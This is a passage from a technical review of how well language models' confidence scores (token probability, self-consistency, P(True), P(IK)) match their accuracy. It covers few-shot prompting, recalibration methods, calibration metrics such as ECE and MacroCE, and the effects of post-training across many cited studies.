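the geometric mean of the token probabilities. Suppose an answer has three tokens with probabilities of 0.5, 0.9 and 0.9. The model would write exactly this answer in about 40% of random runs, but its confidence is 0.74. The exponent makes answers of different lengths comparable, but the result is no longer the probability of any particular event, so nothing guarantees that it will match accuracy.

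The other score was self-consistency. The model answered each question ten times at a temperature of 0.7, which favours likely tokens somewhat more than the model's own probabilities do. The most frequent answer became the prediction.

Si and colleagues were studying what prompting could achieve without further training. They used both scores without recalibration, which they left to future work.

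Using token probability as the confidence score gave an expected calibration error (ECE) of 18.9% on Natural Questions, 3.8% on TriviaQA and 25.0% on HotpotQA. Using self-consistency instead lowered the ECE on Natural Questions and HotpotQA but raised it to 11.9% on TriviaQA, so neither score was better on all three datasets.

Most of the error was overconfidence. Average confidence can't differ from accuracy by more than the ECE, which puts a ceiling on it:

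| Dataset | Accuracy | ECE | Highest possible average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 40.5% | 18.9% | 59.4% |
| TriviaQA | 73.8% | 3.8% | 77.6% |
| HotpotQA | 29.8% | 25.0% | 54.8% |

If the averages were close to these ceilings, as the overconfidence suggests, GPT-3's confidence varied by about 23 points between datasets while its accuracy varied by 44. Its confidence fell on harder questions, but by much less than its accuracy did.

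Strict grading may explain some of this. *Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models* (2023) compared automatic matching with human judgement on the open version of Natural Questions. Matching severely underestimated language models' accuracy, mostly because it rejected correct answers that were worded differently. A model that is confident in one of these rejected answers looks overconfident. If human grading had raised GPT-3's accuracy by ten points, its ECE on Natural Questions might have fallen by about as much. TriviaQA accepts several forms of each answer, so the low ECE on that dataset may partly reflect more lenient grading.

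### More examples, and examples from another dataset

On Natural Questions, accuracy rose from 37.0% with two examples to 40.5% with 16 and 42.8% with 64. The ECE rose from 11.7% with two examples to 13.4% with four and 24.4% with eight, then fell to 18.9% with 16 and 13.4% with 64, so the model was slightly worse calibrated with 64 examples than with two. The peak at eight may be due to which examples were used, since GPT-3's predictions were sensitive to that choice.

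One possible reason is that the examples contained only correct answers. They show GPT-3 what an answer should look like, which can lead it to assign a higher probability to its own answers, but they contain no information about how often it gets such questions wrong.

Si and colleagues also tested whether the model stays calibrated when the examples in its prompt come from a different dataset than the test questions. They used examples from Natural Questions and tested the model on the other two datasets. For comparison, they trained DPR-BERT on Natural Questions. This system retrieves Wikipedia passages and uses a fine-tuned BERT model to pick the answer from them.

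| Test questions | GPT-3, matching examples | GPT-3, examples from Natural Questions | DPR-BERT trained on Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 3.8% | 1.6% | 33.1% |
| HotpotQA | 25.0% | 24.1% | 45.7% |

GPT-3's ECE depended on the test questions and hardly at all on the source of the examples. This agrees with the earlier finding that examples from the right domain did not raise its accuracy, and with the idea that it used examples mainly to recognise the task. It also means that matching examples did not improve its poor calibration on HotpotQA.

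The shift was fairly mild, because all three datasets contain factual questions with short answers. The result therefore gives little evidence about what would happen if the examples were trivia and the test were arithmetic. DPR-BERT's high ECE may also come partly from lower accuracy on unfamiliar questions.

### Keeping only the most confident answers

The set-up for DPR-BERT came from *Re-Examining Calibration* (2022), which criticises the way ECE groups answers into bins. Since a low ECE does not guarantee good discrimination, Si and colleagues also ranked the answers by confidence and measured the accuracy of those at the top:

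| Answers kept | DPR-BERT, Natural Questions | GPT-3 token probability, Natural Questions | GPT-3 self-consistency, Natural Questions | GPT-3 token probability, TriviaQA | GPT-3 token probability, HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 36.1% | 40.5% | 40.2% | 73.8% | 29.8% |
| Top half | 41.9% | 58.8% | 62.0% | 88.5% | 47.6% |
| Top tenth | 60.1% | 83.1% | 77.0% | 95.4% | 68.1% |

On Natural Questions, 83.1% of the tenth of answers GPT-3 was most confident in were correct, compared with 60.1% for DPR-BERT. A small difference in overall accuracy does not explain this gap, which was nearly the same (82.5% and 59.2%) when Si and colleagues selected questions so that every method had an overall accuracy of 35.0%.

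A company with 1,000 such questions could accept GPT-3's 100 most confident answers and expect about 17 errors. GPT-3 would get only about 36% of the other 900 right, so the company would send those to a person or a better system. Whether this is worthwhile depends on the accuracy required. A company that needed 90% accuracy could keep the most confident 40% of answers on TriviaQA, which were 90.5% accurate, but not even the most confident 10% on Natural Questions.

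HotpotQA shows why ranking and calibration need separate tests. Its ECE was the worst of the three datasets, but accuracy on the most confident tenth of answers was more than double the overall accuracy. A user could rely on the model's confidence to rank its HotpotQA answers, but not to estimate how likely each one was to be correct.

Self-consistency ranked answers slightly better than token probability when the most confident half were kept, but worse among the very most confident. Ten runs allow only ten levels of confidence, so many answers probably tied at full agreement. Such ties would explain why, on the questions with matched accuracy, self-consistency scored about the same in the top fifth (71.5%) as in the top tenth (70.5%).

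### Multiple choice: the format matters

Kadavath and colleagues labelled the answer options (A), (B), (C) and so on, and measured the probability the model gave each letter, which avoided the problem of scoring free text. They tested Anthropic base models with 0.8, 3, 12 and 52 billion parameters on BIG-Bench, a large collection of varied tasks, and on several other datasets, including MMLU's exam questions.

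The largest model was well calibrated on most of these, including difficult logic puzzles and TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions. Calibration usually improved with model size. It was good without examples and better with five. Across the BIG-Bench tasks, however, calibration did not noticeably correlate with accuracy, so the model's confidence was not necessarily reliable on tasks it did well.

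Calibration was better when the answer options were labelled with letters than in BIG-Bench's default format, where the options have no labels and the model has to write out the whole answer. With letters, different wordings no longer split the probability of an answer, and the model only has to compare a few concrete options.

The researchers replaced the last option with "none of the above" to test whether the model could judge an option without a better one beside it. Accuracy and calibration both fell sharply. Even the largest model chose the new option too rarely, and neither five nor 20 examples solved the problem. So good calibration among listed options is weak evidence that a model can detect when all of them are wrong.

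A true/false format worked better. Each question appeared once with its correct answer and once with a random wrong one, and the model judged whether the proposed answer was true. The largest model was well calibrated except at very high and very low probabilities, where it was overconfident.

### Asking the model whether its own answer is true

P(True) applies the true/false format to the model's own free-text answers. The tests covered TriviaQA, arithmetic, predicting the missing last word of a passage (LAMBADA), solving school mathematics problems (GSM8K) and writing short Python programs (HumanEval).

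The model was worse at judging its own answers than answers from a dataset. A model tends to write answers it rates as plausible, so it can also rate its own mistakes as correct. Models of every size were better at judging answers from smaller models than from larger ones.

Without examples from the task, P(True) noticeably separated right from wrong answers in the largest model, but its values were poorly calibrated and typically near 50%. Calibration was much better with 20 examples. Adding examples improved the AUROC much less.

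That contrasts with Si and colleagues' result, and the content of the examples may explain why. Each P(True) example consists of a question, a proposed answer and a verdict, and some of the verdicts are "false". From twenty examples of one task, a model can get a rough idea of how often proposed answers are wrong. Si and colleagues' question-answer pairs contained no wrong answers, so they didn't provide this information.

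However, the 20 examples were better matched to the task as well as more numerous. They came from the task itself, while the prompts that Kadavath and colleagues call zero-shot for P(True) contained six fixed examples resembling trivia, arithmetic and fill-in-the-blank questions. Three of those six were true and three false, which might even have encouraged values near 50%.

Showing the model five of its own sampled answers before it judged one of them also helped. This worked well for short answers and less well for code and mathematics. Combining it with 20 examples gave the best Brier score on every task. The small models' low Brier scores on the hard tasks mean little, because those models were nearly always wrong and could score well by giving every answer a P(True) near zero.

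### Predicting success before answering

P(IK), short for the probability that "I know", is a model's estimate, from the question alone, of how likely it is to answer correctly. Kadavath and colleagues added an output to the network for this number and trained the whole model to predict it. This training changes the weights, so the method is not few-shot prompting, but it tests whether a model's confidence generalises to new tasks.

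For each training question, the model wrote 30 answers. If 20 were right, the training set contained 20 copies of the question marked "I know" and 10 marked "I don't know", so the target was about 0.67. The table compares the largest model trained only on TriviaQA with the same model trained on the first four tasks listed. Neither version was trained on GSM8K.

| Test task | AUROC, trained on TriviaQA | AUROC, trained on four tasks | Brier, trained on TriviaQA | Brier, trained on four tasks |
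|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.864 | 0.873 | 0.151 | 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 | 0.194 | 0.042 |
| LAMBADA | 0.606 | 0.853 | 0.431 | 0.108 |
| Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 | 0.164 | 0.109 |
| GSM8K | 0.624 | 0.752 | 0.200 | 0.121 |

A predictor trained only on trivia discriminated better than chance on every task, but its calibration transferred much less well. On arithmetic, it ranked questions very well, but its Brier score was more than four times that of the version trained on the task. On LAMBADA, it gave low values to nearly everything, so its Brier score was far worse than the 0.25 that a constant forecast of 0.5 would get. Transfer generally improved with model size. Training on four tasks instead of trivia alone improved results on GSM8K, although the errors there changed from mostly underconfidence to overconfidence.

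P(IK) changed in response to information in the prompt, although the model had not been trained for this. For an obscure question about a state's rodeo hall of fame, it rose from 18% to 78% when the researchers added the relevant Wikipedia article. Incorrect hints for mathematics problems also raised it, but less than correct ones did.

A predictor like this might measure only how hard a question is for models in general. To check, the researchers compared two 12-billion-parameter models trained on different text, using questions that only one of them got right. On these questions, each model's average P(IK) was about six points higher for those it got right than for those it got wrong. The predictor therefore contained some information about the particular model, but not much.

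Later work suggests that such predictors transfer better between similar tasks than between different ones. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) trained simple linear classifiers, known as probes, on models' internal values taken after the model read the question and before it answered. In models of 7 to 70 billion parameters, probes trained on trivia predicted success on other knowledge datasets better than the models' stated confidence did.

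Jafar, Ghani and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Do Pre-Generation Answer Error Probes Transfer?*, found weaker results with the 4-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3. Moving a probe from one medical dataset to another lowered the average AUROC from 0.62 to 0.56, and moving it between reading-comprehension datasets lowered the average from 0.76 to 0.71. Between medical questions and reading comprehension, the average was about 0.5, no better than chance.

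*The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) offers an explanation, finding that probes for different tasks relied on largely different features. In *From Signals to Transfer* (2026), probes from different sources sometimes ranked the same answers in nearly opposite orders. The P(IK) predictor did better across tasks than these results suggest, perhaps because the researchers retrained an entire 52-billion-parameter model instead of fitting a probe to a fixed one.

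### What carries over to newer models

The exact ECE values from 2022 do not apply to other models and prompts. Kadavath and colleagues studied mainly base models and expected models with further training to be less well calibrated. Kim and Kang (2026) found in *Same Answer, Different Confidence* that token-based scores also depend heavily on the prompt. They applied the length-normalised score to five newer open models on four datasets, and kept each answer fixed while changing the text before it. The average score was 0.15 after a bare question and 0.73 after the prompt that had produced the answer. With the second prompt, the average score exceeded accuracy in all 20 combinations of model and dataset, so these models were overconfident, as Si and colleagues had found GPT-3 to be.

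The two studies used different models and tasks, so they cannot show whether token probability or P(True) is the better score. *ECUAS$_n$* (2026) compares similar scores directly on 455 TriviaQA questions. With human grading, the results for Qwen3.5 9B, an open model from Alibaba, were:

| Confidence | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the answer | 16.4% | 0.923 |
| Asking whether the answer is true | 10.9% | 0.889 |
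| Stated confidence | 20.3% | 0.756 |

Asking whether the answer was true gave the best calibration, and the answer's probability gave the best ranking. When a language model graded the answers, the two scores had almost equal ECEs, so the calibration result depends on how answers are graded. It also depends on which model is tested. In *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026), a true/false check on science questions had a lower ECE than average token likelihood for Microsoft's Phi-2, but a higher one for two Qwen models.

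The finding that larger models are better calibrated needs more caution now than it did in 2022. Two models that are both 80% confident in every answer have ECEs of 20% and 5% if one is right 60% of the time and the other 75%. In *When Calibration Rankings Reverse*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) corrected for such differences in accuracy when comparing small and large open models. Depending on the score and the correction, the model that had looked better calibrated no longer did in up to 53% of comparisons. Some of the improvement with size in the 2022 results may therefore reflect higher accuracy alone.

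Tests of stated confidence in current models also show uneven progress. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) tested 15 frontier models on 200 questions. Larger models and more reasoning effort generally gave better Brier scores, but the most accurate model was not the best calibrated, and newer models were not always better than older ones. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) found that models were overconfident on average, especially on hard tasks, but underconfident on the easiest ones. GPT-3 was also overconfident on TriviaQA and HotpotQA.

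A model can rank questions usefully while forecasting its own success far too high. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to choose open geometry conjectures that it had at least a 50% chance of resolving, and to estimate each chance. On the 87 conjectures that were clearly stated and still open, its average forecast was 61.7%, but it solved nine (10.3%). Its Brier score was 0.351, worse than always forecasting 50%.

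The design probably exaggerated the overconfidence, because selecting only problems with high forecasts favours those whose chances the model overestimated. The AUROC was 0.71, though with only nine successes its standard error is about 0.1. The model solved four of the 17 conjectures with forecasts of at least 75% and five of the other 70. A mathematician could have used the forecasts to decide which conjectures to try first, but they implied about 54 solutions in total, and the model found nine.

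## LLaMA with zero to eight examples: when accuracy and calibration part

In the 2022 tests, five examples improved calibration on lettered questions, while GPT-3 was slightly worse calibrated with 64 factual examples than with two. Zhang and colleagues examined the effect of the first few examples more closely. They measured accuracy and expected calibration error (ECE) for LLaMA models with 7, 13 and 30 billion parameters, given zero, one, two, three, four or eight examples. They used ten bins to calculate ECE and averaged the results over ten repetitions.

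Four of their datasets are ordinary classification tasks. On the other four, which contain questions about common sense, general knowledge and school science, the examples included a written explanation before each answer, and the model wrote one too. In both cases, confidence is the probability of the answer token. These are the results for the largest model, with accuracy in %:

| Dataset | Accuracy, 0 | Accuracy, 1 | Accuracy, 8 | ECE, 0 | ECE, 1 | ECE, 2 | ECE, 4 | ECE, 8 |
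|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 37.0 | 83.0 | 85.5 | 0.261 | 0.043 | 0.049 | 0.049 | 0.047 |
| RTE | 67.2 | 74.2 | 75.2 | 0.023 | 0.051 | 0.060 | 0.048 | 0.058 |
| CB | 50.0 | 69.6 | 79.6 | 0.069 | 0.312 | 0.216 | 0.192 | 0.181 |
| SST-2 | 60.7 | 93.0 | 96.4 | 0.083 | 0.163 | 0.139 | 0.112 | 0.080 |
| Strategy QA | 45.0 | 61.9 | 66.5 | 0.204 | 0.154 | 0.174 | 0.161 | 0.152 |
| Commonsense QA | 35.6 | 58.9 | 65.3 | 0.048 | 0.232 | 0.290 | 0.283 | 0.289 |
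| OpenBook QA | 38.6 | 56.1 | 66.2 | 0.036 | 0.231 | 0.255 | 0.206 | 0.191 |
| World Tree | 53.4 | 57.0 | – | 0.112 | 0.211 | 0.251 | 0.206 | – |
| Average without World Tree | 47.7 | 71.0 | 76.4 | 0.103 | 0.169 | 0.169 | 0.150 | 0.143 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that calibration first gets worse and then better as examples are added. The averages fit this pattern, although the recovery is only partial. The pattern is clearest on SST-2, where ECE doubled with the first example and was back at its starting level with eight. On AG News, by contrast, the first example removed most of the calibration error and the next seven changed little. On Commonsense QA, ECE rose sharply and stayed high.

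The smaller models show a similar pattern. Across the three sizes and four classification datasets, the first example raised the ECE in ten of twelve cases. Going from one example to eight lowered it in ten of the twelve, but the ECE with eight examples was below its zero-shot level in only four.

However, a low ECE without examples is often unimpressive. With no examples, the smallest model got 48.3% of film reviews right, about the same as guessing, yet its ECE was only 0.038.

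### Too cautious on reviews, too confident after explanations

ECE does not show whether confidence is too high or too low, but on SST-2 the accuracy makes this clear. With one example, the largest model was right 93% of the time, so overconfidence could have contributed at most 0.07 to the ECE, even if the model had been fully confident in every answer. The ECE was 0.163, so at least 0.093 of it came from underconfidence. By the same reasoning, underconfidence accounted for at least 0.044 of the ECE of 0.080 with eight examples. The first example raised accuracy more than confidence, and confidence then rose enough to close part of the gap.

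On the tasks with explanations, the models were overconfident. With four examples, the two larger models' confidence on Commonsense QA and OpenBook QA was nearly always above 0.8, but the 30-billion-parameter model was right about 65% of the time.

One question asks what you would do if you were curious but blind and paralysed, and the correct answer is "analyse". The largest model wrote that you could go somewhere to see things, then gave "go somewhere" a probability of 0.972. Once the explanation points to an option, the final letter is easy to predict, so the letter's probability mostly reflects whether the answer follows from the explanation, and much less whether the explanation is right.

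In a sample of 100 questions, larger models and longer prompts produced more wrong answers with high confidence. The model may also write an explanation only when the prompt includes an example, so the number of examples may not fully explain the jump in ECE from zero examples to one.

### Different examples and repeated ones

More examples also make the prompt longer. To separate the effect of length from the effect of additional examples, Zhang and colleagues tested the 7-billion-parameter model on SST-2 with prompts that repeated one example. They repeated the review with its label in one version, and in the other they repeated only the review and gave the label once, at the end.

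| Prompt | Accuracy, 2 | Accuracy, 4 | Accuracy, 8 | ECE, 2 | ECE, 4 | ECE, 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different examples | 87.7 | 91.7 | 95.4 | 0.132 | 0.108 | 0.064 |
| One labelled review repeated | 69.3 | 80.1 | 82.0 | 0.155 | 0.117 | 0.111 |
| Review repeated, label given once | 66.8 | 65.7 | 60.7 | 0.208 | 0.220 | 0.219 |

A single example gave 74.0% accuracy and an ECE of 0.098. Eight copies of a labelled review raised accuracy by 8 points, perhaps because they made the format clearer, while eight different examples raised it by 21. Only the different examples brought the ECE below 0.098.

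Varied examples therefore seem to matter for both accuracy and calibration, but the test does not show what kind of variety is needed. Repeating one example shows the model only one label, which can cause majority label bias. Eight reviews drawn at random from a balanced dataset would all have the same label only about once in 128 draws. Some of the benefit of different examples may therefore come from showing both labels.

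A later experiment reduces this problem by repeating a group of examples. In *Uncertainty Unveiled*, Wang, Sheng and colleagues (2025) gave Llama 3.1 8B either new examples or repeated copies of the same four or ten examples, on AG News and on logic puzzles. They estimated how much of the model's uncertainty came from missing knowledge of the task. Only new examples reduced that part effectively.

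### Temperature scaling and scaling-binning

Zhang and colleagues then tried to recalibrate Llama 2 7B using labelled training data. They fitted a temperature in three ways: once without examples in the prompt, once for each number of examples, and once for each fixed prompt. The table gives the ECE for the last two, averaged over zero to eight examples. These averages are calculated from the individual results because several averages printed in the paper do not match their rows. For example, the printed average for SST-2 with one temperature per number of examples is 0.139, but the values in that row average 0.082.

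| Dataset | Uncorrected | Temperature per number of examples | Temperature per prompt | Scaling-binning per number of examples | Scaling-binning per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 0.099 | 0.082 | 0.077 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| CB | 0.209 | 0.196 | 0.159 | 0.098 | 0.099 |
| RTE | 0.122 | 0.120 | 0.087 | 0.095 | 0.097 |
| AG News | 0.091 | 0.080 | 0.080 | 0.009 | 0.014 |

Temperature scaling helped little, and fitting one temperature for each number of examples even raised the ECE on CB with one example from 0.316 to 0.357. One likely reason is that different prompts cause different errors. If one set of examples makes the model too cautious and another makes it too confident, a shared temperature cannot correct both. Fitting a temperature for each prompt avoids this, and it did noticeably better on CB and RTE. Label bias, which temperature scaling cannot correct, may explain some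 of the remaining error.

Scaling-binning adds a second step:

1. Fit a function that turns the model's probabilities into new ones that better predict the labelled answers.
2. Sort the new probabilities into ten bins, each with the same number of answers.
3. Give every later answer the average of the new probabilities in its bin.

If a bin contained the values 0.78, 0.80 and 0.85, for example, any answer that fell into it would get a confidence of 0.81.

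The method nearly eliminated the measured error on SST-2 and AG News. On RTE, using a separate temperature for each prompt worked slightly better. Zhang and colleagues report that scaling-binning brought the ECE below 0.1. This holds for the averages above, but individual results on CB and RTE were as high as 0.121.

Averaging within bins does not change the overall mean confidence, so the second step cannot by itself correct general overconfidence. The improvement must come from a more suitable function in the first step, or from the coarser scale, where errors in opposite directions cancel within a bin. Zhang and colleagues did not test these two explanations separately or report how well the new confidences separated right answers from wrong ones. On SST-2, where the model is usually right, giving every answer nearly the same high confidence could produce a very low ECE.

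### Giving right and wrong answers equal weight

*Re-Examining Calibration* proposed a measure that does not reward such uniform confidence. The macro-averaged calibration error (MacroCE) takes the average shortfall from 1 among the $n_1$ right answers and the average confidence in the $n_0$ wrong ones, and gives both equal weight:

$$\mathrm{MacroCE} = \frac{1}{2}\left[\frac{1}{n_1}\sum_{i:\,y_i=1}(1-c_i) + \frac{1}{n_0}\sum_{i:\,y_i=0} c_i\right] = \frac{1}{2} - \frac{1}{2}\left(\bar{c}_{\text{right}} - \bar{c}_{\text{wrong}}\right)$$

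Here $\bar{c}$ is the mean confidence in each group. The second form shows that the score depends only on the difference between the two means. If every answer gets the same confidence, the score is 0.5, whatever the accuracy. In tests of DPR-BERT on Natural Questions, temperature scaling cut the ECE from 27.1% to 4.0% but the MacroCE only from 43.6% to 42.5%.

MacroCE rewards separating right answers from wrong ones by confidence, even when the confidences are exaggerated, so it does not measure calibration in the usual sense. The model in the earlier example answered 60 questions with a confidence of 0.9 and 40 with 0.6, and got 75% and 65% of them right. Its MacroCE is 0.483. Replacing the confidences with the true accuracies makes calibration perfect but raises the MacroCE to 0.494. Setting the confidence to 1 for the first group and 0 for the second would lower the MacroCE to 0.442,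 although the ECE would be 0.41.

This helps interpret a result from Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Fact-and-Reflection (FaR) Improves Confidence Calibration of Large Language Models*. They tested text-davinci-003, a version of GPT-3, and found that more examples lowered the ECE but not the MacroCE. They suggest that examples make the model more reliable on questions it can answer, but may make it more confident on questions beyond its ability without helping it answer them.

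Adding examples to the prompt can lower the ECE without changing the MacroCE. Suppose a model is right 60% of the time, with a mean confidence of 0.80 in its right answers and 0.70 in its wrong ones. More examples raise accuracy to 70% and both means by 0.05. Average confidence was 16 points above accuracy and is now 12 points above it, so the ECE can fall. The MacroCE remains 0.45 because the model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones no better than before.

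The evidence for the disagreement is limited. The tests used 229 questions from Strategy QA and 100 from WebQuestions. Some of the MacroCE values also exceed 100%, which is impossible under the formula. The researchers may have added the two halves instead of averaging them, which would double the scores but not change the trend.

### Prompting and fine-tuning on small datasets

If a user has a few hundred labelled examples, fine-tuning is an alternative to putting some of them in the prompt. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models are Miscalibrated In-Context Learners*, compared the two on small training sets with Flan-T5, an instruction-tuned model from Google. These are their ECEs on five datasets:

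| Task | No examples | Examples in the prompt | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether one statement follows from another (ANLI) | 0.356 | 0.351 | 0.316 |
| Sentiment in five grades (SST-5) | 0.142 | 0.183 | 0.403 |
| What a user wants (NLU++) | 0.231 | 0.129 | 0.011 |
| Political manifestos | 0.432 | 0.476 | 0.201 |
| Hate speech | 0.318 | 0.271 | 0.354 |

They also tested SST-2 and RTE, but those results are best left out because the reported ECEs, above 0.8 for both, are too high for accuracies of about 95% and 88%. With two labels whose probabilities sum to one, the chosen label has a probability of at least 0.5. That probability is off by at most 0.5 when the answer is right and by at most 1 when it is wrong, so the ECE cannot exceed about 0.53 on SST-2 or 0.56 on RTE.

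On the other five, examples in the prompt clearly lowered the ECE only for NLU++ and hate speech. Fine-tuning gave a lower ECE than prompting on three of the five and a higher one on two. The researchers think fine-tuning works best on data the model has not seen before and tends to make it overconfident on familiar data. Hate speech, which they count as unseen, only partly fits this explanation, because fine-tuning raised the F1 score from 40.1 to 58.0 but also raised the ECE.

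Combining several prompts helped more consistently. The researchers varied the examples or wording, took the highest probability each label received from any version, and rescaled these to sum to one. For example, if one prompt gives two labels probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and another gives them 0.4 and 0.6, the highest values are 0.9 and 0.6, which become 0.6 and 0.4. Varying both examples and wording cut the ECE of prompting from 0.476 to 0.193 on manifestos and from 0.271 to 0.160 on hate speech. The method needs no extra labelled data, but each version of the prompt requires another run of the model.

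### Possible causes and chance

The first example changes a model's output far more than later ones do. On AG News, the 30-billion-parameter LLaMA gave its chosen label an average probability of 0.214 without examples, 0.821 with one and 0.865 with eight. If the probabilities had been rescaled to sum to one over the four labels, the first figure would be at least 0.25, so other tokens must have held much of the probability. One example is enough to show which words count as answers, but it gives little information about how hard the task is or how common each label is.

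*Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (2025) offers a partial explanation for the later improvement. Models predicting flips of a biased coin often began with poor estimates, then updated them roughly as Bayes' rule prescribes. Suppose a model's starting belief is equivalent to having seen seven heads in ten flips, but the coin is fair. Its estimate of the probability of heads would fall from 0.70 to about 0.61 after eight typical flips, leaving much of the initial error, and to 0.52 after a hundred. This explains slow recovery, but not a rise in ECE with the first example.

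Biases from the prompt could cause that rise. *Surprise Calibration for Better In-Context Learning* (2025) found that, on a paraphrase dataset, one order-related bias weakened as the number of examples grew from 3 to 20. A prompt with only one example also necessarily favours one label.

Chance also affects ECE, particularly on CB. The CB accuracies without examples are all multiples of 1/56, which suggests a test set of 56 questions. If a perfectly calibrated model with about 80% accuracy spread 56 answers evenly over five bins, its ECE would be about 0.10 by chance alone. Repeating the test with other examples in the prompt does not remove this inflation. The rise to 0.312 on CB is probably real, but the later variation between 0.181 and 0.217 means little.

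On Commonsense QA, the ECE with eight examples had a standard deviation of 0.140 across the ten repetitions, which gives a standard error of the mean of about 0.044. The rise from 0.253 with three examples to 0.289 with eight could therefore easily be due to chance.

The appendix also gives different ECEs for some of the same settings. For the largest model on SST-2 with eight examples, it lists 0.287 instead of 0.080, which would mean calibration never recovered. The lower figure is more plausible, because it continues a steady decline and the two smaller models had ECEs of 0.064 and 0.053. Still, the clearest case of calibration getting worse before it improves depends on which table is right.

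### From eight examples to 256

Results for newer models are also mixed. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026) tested the stated confidence of Olmo 3 7B, Qwen3 8B and gpt-oss-20b with zero and three examples in the prompt. For all three models, the examples slightly improved the Brier score on school mathematics and slightly worsened it on trivia, where Qwen3's score rose from 0.246 to 0.272.

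Wang and colleagues used prompts with up to 256 examples. Adding examples generally raised accuracy and lowered uncertainty, measured by the entropy of the predictions. On easy tasks the first few examples brought most of the change, while logic puzzles often needed more than a hundred. Qwen1.5 7B was less consistent. On Commonsense QA, going from 4 to 32 examples made it more uncertain on 76% of the questions, and its accuracy dropped.

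Discrimination improved with long prompts in some cases only. The table gives the AUROC, with uncertainty used to predict which answers are wrong:

| Model and task | 1 example | 8 examples | 128 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, AG News | 0.686 | 0.735 | 0.837 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Commonsense QA | 0.563 | 0.673 | 0.798 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, SST-2 | 0.714 | 0.748 | 0.750 |
| Mistral 7B, Commonsense QA | 0.739 | 0.733 | 0.728 |
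| Qwen1.5 7B, Commonsense QA | 0.768 | 0.801 | 0.770 |

Wang and colleagues recommend using many examples because doing so improves both accuracy and confidence. But they did not measure ECE, and greater confidence is an improvement only if accuracy justifies it. On AG News, going from 8 to 256 examples cut the uncertainty of Qwen2.5 14B from 0.113 to 0.065, while accuracy rose only from 88.9% to 90.5%. This change may have improved calibration if the model was underconfident with eight examples, but it probably worsened calibration if the model was already overconfident.

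## The same model before and after post-training

Nearly everyone who uses a language model uses a post-trained one, which has been trained further to follow instructions and hold conversations. Post-training usually makes a model more accurate but its confidence less reliable. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives an early and well-known example. On a subset of MMLU's exam questions, the expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.007 for the base model and 0.074 for the post-trained model.

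OpenAI compared the probabilities of all four options with how often each was right, which gives a smaller error than using the chosen answers alone. If a model's probability for its chosen answer is 15 percentage points too high, its probabilities for the other three are too low by 15 points in total, and the average error over the four is only 7.5 points. GPT-4's ECE of 0.074 could therefore mean that it was about 15 points too confident in its chosen answers.

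Zhang and colleagues saw the same pattern when they compared LLaMA with three related post-trained models. Alpaca is LLaMA fine-tuned on instructions with answers written by text-davinci-003, and Vicuna is LLaMA fine-tuned on people's conversations with ChatGPT. LLaMA2-Chat starts from the newer Llama 2 and adds training on human preferences. All three were more accurate than LLaMA but less well calibrated. The differences were largest on reasoning tasks and for Vicuna.

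### Why predicting the next word can calibrate a model

A base model learns by predicting text. For each token, its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. Suppose a particular token comes next in a fraction $q$ of similar cases, and the model always gives it a probability $p$. The average loss is then

$$L(p) = -q \log p - (1-q)\log(1-p),$$

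if we treat all other tokens as one alternative. The slope of this curve is zero only where $p = q$, so the loss is lowest when the probability matches the frequency. A model that is 70% confident but right 60% of the time has an average loss of 0.696. Lowering its confidence to 60% would reduce the loss to 0.673, and training tends to find such improvements.

This is enough to explain good calibration on multiple-choice questions, where the whole answer is one token, but it may not explain calibration on free text, where one answer can have many wordings.

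### From words to the meaning of an answer

Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, extend the argument to whole answers. They group all the responses a model could give by meaning, and take the total probability of the largest group as its confidence. Then they ask whether the model could lower its loss by making this group more or less likely. Such an adjustment has the form

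$$\tilde{p}(z) \propto p(z)\, e^{\tau(c)} \text{ for responses in the largest group}, \qquad \tilde{p}(z) \propto p(z) \text{ for the rest},$$

where $z$ is a response, $c$ is the model's confidence, and $\tau$ is any rule that assigns each level of confidence a number between −1 and 1. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated on meanings exactly when no rule of this kind would lower its loss.

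A trained model will have made these adjustments only if they were easy to learn. Suppose a model answers "Paris" with probability 0.3, "It's Paris" with 0.4 and "It's Rome" with 0.3. Its confidence in Paris is 0.7, but answers with that confidence are right only 60% of the time. The corrected probabilities are 0.26, 0.34 and 0.40, so the model has to raise the probability of starting with "It's" from 0.70 to 0.74. It can only get this right if it can estimate, before writing a word, how likely each opening is to end in Paris or Rome.

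So the model must be able to predict the distribution of its own answers from the question alone, but it does not have to know which answer is correct. The proof covers only the link between calibration and the lack of an easy improvement. Nakkiran and colleagues assume that ordinary training finds all the easy improvements. They have partial theoretical support for this assumption, which applies only to questions similar to the training text.

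The researchers tested the theory in more than 650 experiments on models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Every prompt contained five examples answered in the style they wanted, which was either a word or phrase, a full sentence, or reasoning followed by an answer. For each question, they sampled 50 responses, grouped them by meaning and used the largest group's share of the responses as the model's confidence, which is a form of self-consistency. The questions came from TriviaQA, two mathematics datasets and SimpleQA, a set of factual questions chosen to be hard for OpenAI's models.

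Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, whether in a phrase or a sentence. Even models with fewer than a billion parameters did well, and calibration error did not correlate with accuracy. Kadavath and colleagues had found that larger models were better calibrated, but they measured the probability of an answer letter instead of agreement between samples.

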